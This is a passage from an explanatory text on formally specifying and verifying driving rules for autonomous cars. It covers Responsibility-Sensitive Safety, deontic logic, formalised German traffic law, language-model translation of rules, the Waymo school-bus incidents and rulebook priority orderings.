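These measurements don't prove that EthicAR will keep to any limit in the next scene. Even a perfect record in 75 independent scenes is compatible with a failure rate of almost 4%, since an agent that fails that often has about a 5% chance of passing all 75. Li and Okhrin also assume reliable perception and give the agent accurate information about the traffic around it, so their results don't cover perception errors, such as failing to detect a cyclist.

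A designer can add rules that check a learned policy's actions while the car is driving. In AgentSpec, a language for such rules, each rule has a trigger, which is the event that starts a check, and a predicate, which is the condition to test. For the icy road, the trigger could be "the car has planned a new path" and the predicate "*detected* is true and the planned speed is above 30". If the predicate is true, the rule reduces the speed. This enforces the belief version of the ice rule on each new plan. But the rule does nothing between triggers, and unlike a shield, it doesn't slow the car down in advance because ice might appear.

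### Proofs about steering networks

Some driving systems use a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, prove limits on how far fog, darkness or a low sun can change such a network's steering. They trained one network in clear conditions and another in mixed conditions for each of two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial road. The proof has four steps:

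1. At many points along the road, create a clear image and one in fog, for example, from the same camera position.
2. Define all the blends of the two images, from strength 0 (clear) to strength 1 (full fog).
3. Pass this whole range of images through the network mathematically. This gives an interval that must contain the steering command for every blend.
4. Average the largest possible changes in steering along the road, and compare the result with a tolerance.

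The car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane. A constant steering error of *δ* radians lasting *T* seconds moves a car with speed *v* and wheelbase *L* sideways by about *v*²*T*²*δ*/(2*L*). At 8.94 m/s, with a wheelbase of 3.005 metres and an error lasting 1.85 seconds, the car stays in its lane if the steering error is no more than about 0.84 degrees.

The proofs agreed with test drives in all six combinations of network and bad visibility on the highway, and in four of the six on the arterial road. On the arterial road, the network trained in mixed conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but its steering could exceed the tolerance if the strength of the fog or darkness varied in the worst possible way between the 133 points along the road. No test drive included such variation. The networks also passed in clear conditions, but Ghalan and colleagues note that this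 result is vacuous because the method measures changes from the clear image.

The proof limits the average change in steering on a fixed set of images, but it doesn't show that the car stays in its lane. In full fog on the arterial road, the steering of the network trained in clear conditions changed by only 69% of the tolerance on average, yet the car left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the change reaching 101% at a fog strength of 0.41, but a result at that strength can't explain a failure in full fog. An average can also hide a long drift to the left followed by one to the right. The link between the tolerance and the car's path is partly empirical, because Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85 seconds to fit test drives on the highway.

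A network like this has no variable called *detected*, so an engineer can't even write the belief version of the ice rule for it. If the network also controlled the speed, the engineer could create dry and icy images of the same road and prove that the network obeys a speed limit at the icy end of the range between them. That proof would cover only the roads in those images and ice that looks like the ice in them.

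## Can a rule for keeping a safe distance be proved to prevent collisions?

The ice rule concerns only a car and the road, but a collision usually also depends on how other people drive. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't guarantee that no other vehicle will hit it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore aimed for a weaker guarantee, that a self-driving car never causes a collision. They call their proposal Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

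All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, and they wanted a proof because testing would take too long. Their target was one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. They estimated that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it met this target, and start again after every change to its planning software.

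### Five rules of care

In tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, people have a duty to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS interprets this duty for drivers as five rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, and never just take it.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a collision without causing another, do so.

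Under the third rule, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. The first rule leads to a formula for the distance between two cars.

### The safe distance

In the worst case that can reasonably happen, the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can during its response time, then brakes only gently. The distance is safe if the rear car still stops without hitting the front car.

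Let *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒇 be the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* the response time, *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration, *b* its gentlest braking, and *B* the front car's hardest braking. A car that brakes steadily from speed *v* at a rate *b* travels *v*²/(2*b*) before it stops. The safe distance is therefore the rear car's total travel minus the front car's, or zero if that is negative:

*d* = max(0, *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*𝒇²/(2*B*))

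Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, *a* is 3 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s²:

| Part | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car travels while responding | 20 × 1 + ½ × 3 × 1² | 21.5 |
| Rear car brakes from 23 m/s | 23² / (2 × 4) | 66.1 |
| Front car brakes from 20 m/s | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 |
| Safe distance | | 62.6 |

The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, but they could in principle collide earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that *b* is smaller than *B*. Under this assumption, once the rear car is faster than the front car, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

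This assumption can fail on a partly icy road. Suppose the front car is on ice, travelling at 20 m/s, and can brake at only 2 m/s². The rear car is on dry road, travelling at 30 m/s, and can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car needs 99.6 metres to stop, including its response time, and the front car needs 100, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But if the rear car is 5 metres behind, it will hit the front car within half a second.

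### From an unsafe distance to a duty to brake

RSS doesn't require the invariant "the distance is always safe". No driver could guarantee that, because the front car can make the distance unsafe just by slowing down. Instead, an unsafe distance triggers a *proper response*. With the numbers above, the rear car has these duties:

| Situation | Duty |
|---|---|
| Distance unsafe for less than 1 second | Accelerate at no more than 3 m/s² |
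| Distance unsafe for 1 second or longer | Brake at 4 m/s² or harder |
| Distance unsafe and car stationary | Stay stationary |

If *u* is the number of seconds the distance has been unsafe, the duty to brake is a conditional invariant, G(*u* ≥ 1 → braking ≥ 4 or speed = 0). Like the braking version of the ice rule, it requires something the car can do from any state. The front car also has a duty not to brake harder than 8 m/s².

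Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that a rear car which always makes the proper response never hits the car in front, provided that the front car keeps its own duty and doesn't reverse. Their proof is by induction, but over periods of driving instead of single steps:

1. When the rear car first sets off, the distance is safe, because the proper response forbids it to set off otherwise.
2. While the distance remains safe, the cars can't collide, since the distance has to become unsafe before it reaches zero.
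3. If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car makes the proper response. The formula leaves it enough room to stop, so there is no collision before the distance is safe again or the car is stationary.
4. A stationary car may set off again only when the distance is safe, and the argument then returns to step 2.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) gives a computer-checked proof of this claim, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion. The proof's inductive invariant is that the place where the rear car could stop is never beyond the place where the front car could stop. The weaker condition that the cars have not collided isn't inductive, because it is still true just before a crash. The paper also proves that the formula gives the shortest safe distance. If the cars start any closer, some behaviour that RSS permits leads to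 a collision.

The proofs also cover two cars driving towards each other in the same lane, where both must brake. With the same numbers, the safe distance in this case is about 175 metres.

On a road with several lanes, RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are unsafe, and the proper response depends on which became unsafe last. If a car drifts towards the one beside it, the sideways distance was the last to become unsafe, so the drifting car must stop moving sideways. Strauss and Mitsch left this case for future work, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a pen-and-paper induction argument for it.

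Under RSS, a car can work out its response to each other car separately, then obey the strictest limit. This works because the limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Choosing the numbers

Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s², but the rear car's safe distance was calculated for braking of at most 8 m/s². The front car stops in 20 metres instead of 25. A rear car that started 62.6 metres behind and did the worst that RSS permits would hit it at about 23 km/h.

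The safe distance at 20 m/s varies widely with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|
| As above | 62.6 |
| Response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration up to 2 m/s² | 34.1 |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 67.6 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 87.6 |
| Ice: *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *B* = 2 m/s² | 141.0 |

The second row uses example values from *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), which takes them from a study of how cars follow one another. The ice values are only for illustration.

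Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher value of *B* covers more of what front cars really do but makes the rear car keep a longer distance. At the extreme, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which prevents normal traffic flow. They want regulators to choose the values, with different ones for wet, icy and snowy roads. The theorem holds for every row of the table, so it can't be used to decide how much risk is reasonable.

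The proof also assumes that the rear car knows the distance and both speeds. If its sensors overestimate the distance by 5 metres, the car will start its response too late. Hasuo mentions research on making the rules tolerate such errors.

### What a car ought to see to

Besides its formulas for motion, RSS has five rules about what drivers ought to do. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) wrote some of these rules in Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU), a deontic logic that the philosopher John Horty developed.

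In DAU, an agent chooses an action at each moment, and each action leaves several futures open because other agents are choosing too. Every future has a numerical value. One action dominates another if it leads to better futures whatever the other agents do, and an action is optimal if no other action dominates it. An agent *sees to it* that A is true if A is true in every future that its action leaves open. It *ought* to see to it that A is true if every optimal action would ensure that A is true.

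*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) gives the example of a car behind a slower one on a two-way road. It can stay in its lane or overtake by using the oncoming lane. All the futures in which it stays have higher values, so it ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, it then ought to get back into its lane.

This adds obligation and agency to G(C → P). An obligation can exist even when the car does the opposite. Agency concerns whether the car brought about what happened, which makes no difference to whether G(C → P) is true. For example, a car that skids into the next lane has changed lanes, but it didn't see to it that it changed lanes.

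DAU can also express a conditional obligation, "given C, the car ought to see to it that P". Evaluating it means ignoring the futures in which C is false and finding the best actions over the remaining futures, using values that the designer supplies.

### Ambiguities in the rules

The rule "Do not hit someone from behind" can be read in at least two ways in DAU. If the car ought to see to it that no such collision happens, the obligation disappears once a collision is unavoidable, because nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. If the car ought only to refrain from deliberately causing the collision, the obligation remains, but an unavoidable collision doesn't violate it.

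The right-of-way rule is incomplete. If no car may take right of way and no car has to give it, every car can obey the rule by waiting forever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add an obligation for the cars as a group to give right of way to one of them.

Their first formula for not taking right of way requires that a car either doesn't proceed or has right of way from everyone else. If the car is sliding on a wet road and can't help proceeding, only the second option is left, which leads to the strange conclusion that the car ought to make everyone else give way. They replaced the formula with "if the car has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed". The same argument applies to this version, because it is a material implication, equivalent to "the car has right of way or does not proceed". A conditional obligation, "given that it has no right of way, the car ought not to proceed",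 would avoid the problem because it ceases to hold when the car can't stop.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered the fourth and fifth rules too vague to formalize. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define both mathematically, but their definitions include further assumptions, such as a maximum speed for vehicles hidden from view.

### Checking a motorway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a model checker for DAU. They tried it on a simplified model of Alain Girault's published controller, which takes a car onto and off a motorway. Girault had shown that no collisions occur if every car uses this controller.

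The model checker tests whether the car has an obligation, given the values of its possible futures, not whether it fulfils that obligation. In the original model, the car has no obligation to see to it that it never collides, except after it has given up trying to enter the motorway. A reckless driver could hit the car whatever it did, so it can't guarantee on its own that it will avoid collisions.

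Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the model so that a collision happens only if the car refuses to yield and another car is also aggressive. They tried two sets of values and checked the car's obligations at the point where it can yield:

| | Original model | Changed model, yielding is best | Changed model, refusing to yield is also optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought the car to ensure that it doesn't collide at the next step? | No | Yes | No |
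| May it deliberately drive aggressively? | No | No | Yes |

Rewarding courtesy can remove a useful permission. In the original model, the car was permitted to leave the motorway within four steps, as an ambulance might need to. When courteous driving was best, the car could lose this permission, because every optimal action kept it on the motorway for longer.

### Proving longer manoeuvres

Each driving situation needs its own safety rule and its own proof. Hasuo describes a rule as a condition that the car can check immediately, paired with a proper response. The rule is correct if a car that starts the response while the condition holds will not collide. Since the condition is that the car is safe, the car must start the response before the condition fails.

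To prove such rules, Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, developed a program logic, which is a set of rules for deriving what a program achieves. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains its basic statement:

[A] *α* [B] : S

If A is true when the program *α* starts, then *α* finishes, B is true at the end, and S is true throughout. For a safe-distance rule, A is the distance condition, *α* is the proper response and S is the absence of a collision. B can describe a goal, so a proof can rule out a car that avoids collisions but never reaches its goal.

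Suppose a car must cross two lanes and stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. Braking whenever another car is too close would prevent collisions, but the car might never reach the shoulder. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes how the method works backwards from the goal:

1. Find the condition from which the car can stop at the right place on the shoulder.
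2. Make this condition the goal of the change onto the shoulder, and find the condition from which the car can achieve it.
3. Do the same for the earlier lane change, and so on back to the start.

The logic then joins the proofs. If *α* leads from A to B and *β* leads from B to C, then *α* followed by *β* leads from A to C. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the same logic for intersections.

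The program logic includes the equations of motion, so it can be used to prove that a particular distance is long enough, but it has no operator for obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out the equations of motion, so their DAU formulas can express a duty not to hit the car in front but can't show that 63 metres is enough to fulfil it.

A complete set of rules would have to cover a huge number of situations, and a learned driving system is too complex to prove compliant. Hasuo suggests letting the learned system drive until a safety condition is about to fail, then switching to a simple controller that makes the proper response. This is similar to a shield. It protects only in situations that have a rule, but rules can be added to cover more situations.

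### A moral duty or a way to assign blame?

Under RSS, a driver is responsible for a collision if they didn't make the proper response. Hasuo points out that this would help manufacturers, who currently face an unclear risk of liability. A manufacturer could use the record of a car's compliance as evidence that it acted responsibly.

But a car can avoid blame without taking care. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car need not slow down for the pedestrian. If the pedestrian steps out while there is room to stop, the car must brake, but if there isn't room, the car is not responsible. A careful driver who saw a small child at the kerb would probably slow down anyway.

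Under the fifth rule, if another driver doesn't respond properly, the car must try to avoid a collision, for example by braking or moving sideways, even though the other driver is at fault. The manoeuvre must not conflict with the car's proper response to any other car.

Some collisions leave no one clearly at fault. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance when the front car swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the rear car hits that vehicle. The rear car was entitled to assume that the front car would respond properly to anything ahead, and the front car hit nobody. To rule this out at 30 m/s, the rear car would need a gap of at least 45 metres, even if it could respond instantly and brake at 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this as too defensive for normal motorway driving. They prove that such collisions can't happen if everyone responds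 properly, but the proof doesn't cover roads where some people fail to do so.

RSS also does little to prevent collisions between other road users. If a car brakes repeatedly for no reason, the driver behind may brake too, and a third driver may then hit the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that RSS allows a car to facilitate such accidents, because its rules for each car cover only collisions involving that car. They support this with a theorem that failing to refrain from something, when one could refrain, is the same as doing it.

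The theorem doesn't quite fit the example. In DAU, a car sees to an accident only if its action guarantees the accident whatever the others do, but here the third driver could have kept a safe distance. Under RSS, that driver is to blame. The moral objection is still reasonable, because someone who brakes needlessly and foresees the accident does wrong, even if another driver could have prevented it.

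### RSS and industry standards

A standard could settle some of the assumptions that RSS leaves open, such as how hard a car should expect others to brake. In 2022, Hasuo reported that people often advocated RSS in standards discussions, and singled out the work towards IEEE 2846, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Mansion and colleagues use the RSS distance to express dangerous situations from another standard in temporal logic. Neither use obliges a manufacturer to adopt RSS, and a formula that identifies a dangerous situation need not require a particular response.

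## How is traffic law turned into formulas a car can be checked against?

A car can keep the RSS distance at all times and still break the law, for example by making a U-turn on a motorway. To check for this, an engineer needs formulas for what the law requires, but statutes use words such as "endangered" that no sensor can measure.

### One paragraph of German law

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues translated part of the German rules on overtaking in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017). They divided the work into two tasks. Codification turns each sentence of the law into a formula but leaves the words in it undefined. Concretisation, which they found harder, defines each word in terms of positions, speeds and distances.

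Under German law, a driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anybody following. Court decisions and legal commentaries make this more precise. The driver behind may have to slow down, as long as they can do so safely and don't hit the overtaking car. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore interpret the rule as a duty to keep a safe distance from the cars behind, and they treat two further sentences in a similar way:

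| The law | Interpretation | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Do not endanger those following when moving left | Keep a safe distance from cars in the fast lane | G(begin overtaking → safe distance to the rear) |
| Return to the right lane as soon as possible | Return once the gap is large enough | G(start merging ↔ safe to return) |
| Do not obstruct the overtaken road user | Keep a safe distance from that road user | G(finish overtaking → safe distance to the rear) |

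The first and third formulas are conditional invariants. The second uses ↔ ("exactly when") because the driver must not return too early or too late. This formula works only if "safe to return" is true at a single moment, when the gap first becomes large enough. If "safe to return" stayed true as the gap grew, the car would violate the formula one step after it started to merge.

Rizaldi and colleagues define overtaking by four moments:

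1. The car touches the line between the lanes.
2. It is completely in the left lane.
3. It touches the line again.
4. It is completely back in its original lane.

A program looks for these moments in a recording of the car's journey and checks the formulas. Rizaldi and colleagues used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove parts of the program correct. For example, they proved that if the program reports the first two moments, the car was on the line at the first and completely in the next lane at the second.

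No such proof can show that the definition matches the law. The program ignores a move to the left if the car never moves back. A driver who pulls out just in front of a faster car and stays in the left lane therefore never "begins overtaking", so this dangerous manoeuvre satisfies the first formula. But a driver who changes lanes and returns on an empty road counts as overtaking, because the definition doesn't require a second vehicle.

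### Time to recover after a cut-in

In 2020, the same research group, led by Matthias Althoff in Munich, published *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, which covers nine rules for German motorways. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues drew on the German regulations, an international convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They restated each rule in precise everyday language that lawyers could check, then wrote it as a formula.

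Their rule on safe distance requires a car to stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if that vehicle stops suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the distance unsafe, the car must restore it within a fixed time, *t*c. For another vehicle *o*, the formula is in effect:

G(*o* is ahead in the same lane ∧ ¬O≤*t*c(*o* starts to cut in) → the distance to *o* is safe)

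The past-time operator O ("once") is true here if *o* started to cut in at some moment during the last *t*c seconds. "Starts to cut in" means *o* is cutting in now but wasn't in the previous state. If the formula used only "is cutting in", the recovery time would run from the end of the manoeuvre instead of the beginning.

The formula is more lenient than the rule as stated in everyday language. It requires nothing during the recovery time, so the car may even accelerate towards the vehicle that cut in, whereas RSS would require it to brake after its response time. The recovery time also applies when *o* cuts in at a safe distance, so the car behind may still drive too close until that time ends.

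Another of the nine rules forbids braking abruptly without a reason, which RSS largely tolerates. The rule allows abrupt braking when the distance to the vehicle ahead is unsafe, so a driver recovering from a cut-in can obey both rules.

In at least two other cases, the formula doesn't match the sentence it came from:

- **Stopping.** The sentence forbids stopping if the car isn't in congestion *or* the vehicle directly ahead isn't standing still. The formula forbids it only if the car isn't in congestion *and* no vehicle ahead is standing still. A car that stops behind a broken-down lorry on an otherwise clear road violates the sentence but satisfies the formula.
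- **Entering vehicles.** The sentence forbids moving into the right lane when a vehicle ahead is about to enter from a ramp. The formula uses F ("eventually") with no time limit, so a car in the left lane at that moment may not use the right lane for the rest of the recording, even many kilometres later. A limit of a few seconds would fix this.

### Human drivers as a test

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. A recorded driver who violates a formula may have broken the law, or the formula may be wrong. The formula about entering vehicles would misclassify few drivers in a recording of a few hundred metres, but on a long journey it would count many law-abiding drivers as violators.

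The result also depends on the numbers in the formula. Suppose two cars are travelling at 130 km/h (36 m/s) and can brake equally hard. The safe distance is the speed multiplied by the rear driver's reaction time, which is 36 metres for a reaction time of 1 second and 11 metres for 0.3 seconds. A driver 25 metres behind the car in front therefore violates the rule if the formula assumes 1 second, but not if it assumes 0.3 seconds. Maierhofer and colleagues expect autonomous cars to obey the law without disrupting traffic because these cars react faster than people. For the same reason, a formula that uses an autonomous car's reaction time is too lenient for judging human drivers.

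The share of drivers who violate a formula means little until someone has looked at individual cases. If most violators are following too closely by any reasonable standard, their driving is at fault, but if lawyers consider most of them lawful, the formula needs changing.

Some versions of temporal logic also measure how far a car is from violating a rule, which *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* calls the robustness of compliance. If the gap must be at least 50 metres and is 44, the robustness is −6. The robustness of a conditional rule C → P is the larger of the robustness of P and that of "not C". This can be misleading when the two have different units. For example, suppose a car driving above 100 km/h must keep a gap of at least 50 metres. A car doing 101 km/h with a gap of 10 metres scores −40 for the gap and −1 for the speed, so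 its overall score is −1, which makes a large violation look small.

### Junction rules inside an agent

Recordings cover only what has already happened. Alves, Dennis and Fisher instead put junction rules from the UK Highway Code into an agent and model-check its choices, much as Dennis and Fisher did for the aircraft and the rescue robot. For a stop sign, a suitable property might be G(enter the junction → the car has stopped ∧ it believes that the way is clear).

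Junction rules depend heavily on where things are. According to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), none of the earlier formalisations it reviews represented these spatial aspects, and only one dealt with junctions. (In 2022, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, covered German junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.)

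*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) sets out a plan for getting from the text of a highway code to a verified agent:

1. Write the spatial parts of a rule, such as "there is a stop sign ahead", in a logic designed for roads.
2. Draw a diagram of the order in which things must happen.
3. Add time limits, which turns the diagram into a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks.
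4. Build an agent that follows the rule, then model-check both the automaton and the agent.

*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) also suggests running the automata for several rules side by side to find conflicts. Getir Yaman and colleagues later did this for their robots' rules.

The approaches lead to different kinds of result:

| Approach | What it examines | What it establishes |
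|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues | One recorded journey | Whether the journey satisfies the formulas, using a program with proved components |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | One recorded or planned journey | Whether the journey satisfies the nine formulas |
| Alves, Dennis and Fisher | Every course of events in a model | Whether the agent's choices follow the rule, given its beliefs |

The first two can detect a violation caused by a faulty sensor if the recording is accurate, but they can't rule out future violations.

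### Translation by language models

Translating a highway code by hand takes both lawyers and logicians, so researchers have turned to language models. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) used them to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic, which can express time limits and which Maierhofer and colleagues also use. The rules came from the German regulations and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and the models included GPT-4, as *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) notes. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates in four stages into Prolog, a logic programming language that researchers had used much earlier to formalise the British Nationality Act.

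A language model can produce a formula that breaks the rules of the notation. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) addresses this by making the model's output follow the grammar. But the formulas human experts wrote for stopping and for entering vehicles were also grammatical, even though the experts had confused "and" with "or" and left out a time limit. Constraining the grammar wouldn't catch such mistakes in a model's output.

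Even if a model translated 95% of rules correctly, a code of 200 rules would contain about ten wrong formulas, and nobody would know which. One way to find them is to have the model translate each rule twice and search for a run that satisfies only one of the two formulas. A lawyer can then decide whether that run complies with the rule, without reading any logic. However, this misses mistakes that appear in both translations.

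Mistakes matter less when the formulas are only used to generate tests. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models to draft specifications of dangerous driving situations. A bad draft may waste a test or leave a danger untested, but it doesn't directly control how a car drives.

### Passing a stopped school bus

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and remain stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to do so. By 20 November, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations that school year. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) describes one in which a car drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

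Similar incidents happened in Atlanta, and one of them led the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to open an investigation in October 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued along its left side.

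The rule has the same form as the one for a red light. If "bus signalling" means that a stopped school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, the formula is:

G(bus signalling ∧ car not past the bus → X(car not past the bus))

As with ice, a car can't always comply if the context begins without warning. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 31 metres to stop, so it can't obey if the signals come on when it is 20 metres from the bus. The context should therefore exclude cars that are already too close to stop, or the car should slow down whenever it sees a school bus that might be about to signal.

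The formula also needs a definition of "past the bus". A line across the road beside the bus would work for a car approaching from ahead or behind, but the car in Atlanta came from the side. It is also not obvious when the context should begin. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo about cars that passed a bus while it was preparing to load or unload, doing so, or finishing, and about any that passed while the stop arm was extended. The first category includes the moment when the arm starts to move.

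### Why the cars drove on

What happened had a different cause, which Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

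So in these cases, the cars had recognised the bus but wrongly ranked "do not obstruct priority vehicles" above "remain stopped for a school bus". Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November so that remaining stopped takes precedence, and filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. With Mermet and Simon's transformation, the corrected rule about obstruction would be G(in the way ∧ ¬bus signalling → move on).

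Model checking might have found the mistake before August. The feature already existed, but the problem appeared only when the new predictions caused the software to classify its own car as "in the way" more often. A road test can easily miss a rare combination of "bus signalling" and "in the way", but a model checker would check it if engineers can separate the decision-making component from the rest of the software.

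An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

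Here the failure was in recognising the context. The two versions of the rule, about facts and about beliefs, distinguish the cases if we treat the assistant's answer as the car's belief:

| | Belief version: remain stopped if the car believes the bus is signalling | Factual version: remain stopped if the bus is signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Priority error, autumn 2025 | Violated | Violated |
| Wrong answer, January 2026 | Kept | Violated |

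Changing the priorities couldn't have prevented the second incident. A more cautious design could require the car to stay where it is unless its own sensors also show that the signals are off, but the car might then wait a long time behind a parked bus whenever its sensors were wrong.

### After the recall

The Austin school district complained that five of the 19 violations by Waymo cars happened after the company assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. But the district reported another incident on 1 December, according to a Reuters article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Waymo refused the district's request to stop operating around schools at the busiest times.

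On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, this time into whether the recall had fixed the problem. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA has identified happened after the update was complete. The investigation will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

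The update didn't end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the new investigation came about 50 weeks later. If incidents had continued at the same rate, about 85% of them would have happened after the update, ignoring school holidays and changes in fleet size. "Most" could mean more or less than 85%.

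A single violation makes the formula false, however rarely cars break the rule. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That is possible, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January, but it is a claim about how often cars break the rule.

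Waymo also says it has received no citations involving school buses since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. But citations undercount violations. The first incident that Waymo traced to the priority error, on 22 September 2025, didn't lead to a citation.

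## How should a car rank rules it cannot all obey?

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The law requires at least 1.5 metres of clearance when overtaking and forbids crossing the line, but the lane is too narrow to leave that much room. The car can pass too closely, cross the line, or follow the cyclist until the line ends.

A car could use Mermet and Simon's priority rules to decide which rule to break. But in their formulas a rule is either kept or broken, so touching the line for a second counts the same as driving a kilometre on the wrong side of the road.

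### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every run a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance and higher scores mean worse violations. A run includes the movements of everyone on the road.

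The designer has to choose how to score violations. If exceeding a limit of 45 km/h always scores 1, a car that has already broken the limit cannot improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

One rule may outrank another, two rules may have equal rank, or the designer may leave two rules unranked relative to each other. The order on rules then gives an order on runs:

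Run *x* is at least as good as run *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, *x* violates some higher-priority rule less than *y* does.

Here are some invented scores for the three ways of dealing with the cyclist:

| Manoeuvre | Clearance (metres short of 1.5) | Solid line (seconds across it) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 4 | 0 |
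| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Suppose the designer ranks clearance above the other two rules but doesn't rank those two against each other. Crossing the line is then better than squeezing past, because it does worse on the line rule but better on clearance, which has higher priority. Staying behind is better than squeezing past for the same reason.

The rulebook ranks neither crossing the line nor staying behind above the other. Crossing does worse on the line rule, staying behind does worse on delay, and the two tie on clearance, the only rule that could outweigh either difference. The rulebook therefore excludes squeezing past and lets the manufacturer choose between the other two.

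If the designer ranks all the rules without ties, the better of two runs is the one that does better on the highest-ranked rule where they differ, however small the difference. Drechsler and Plump's program compares runs this way. Engineers call the search for the best run under such a ranking minimum-violation planning.

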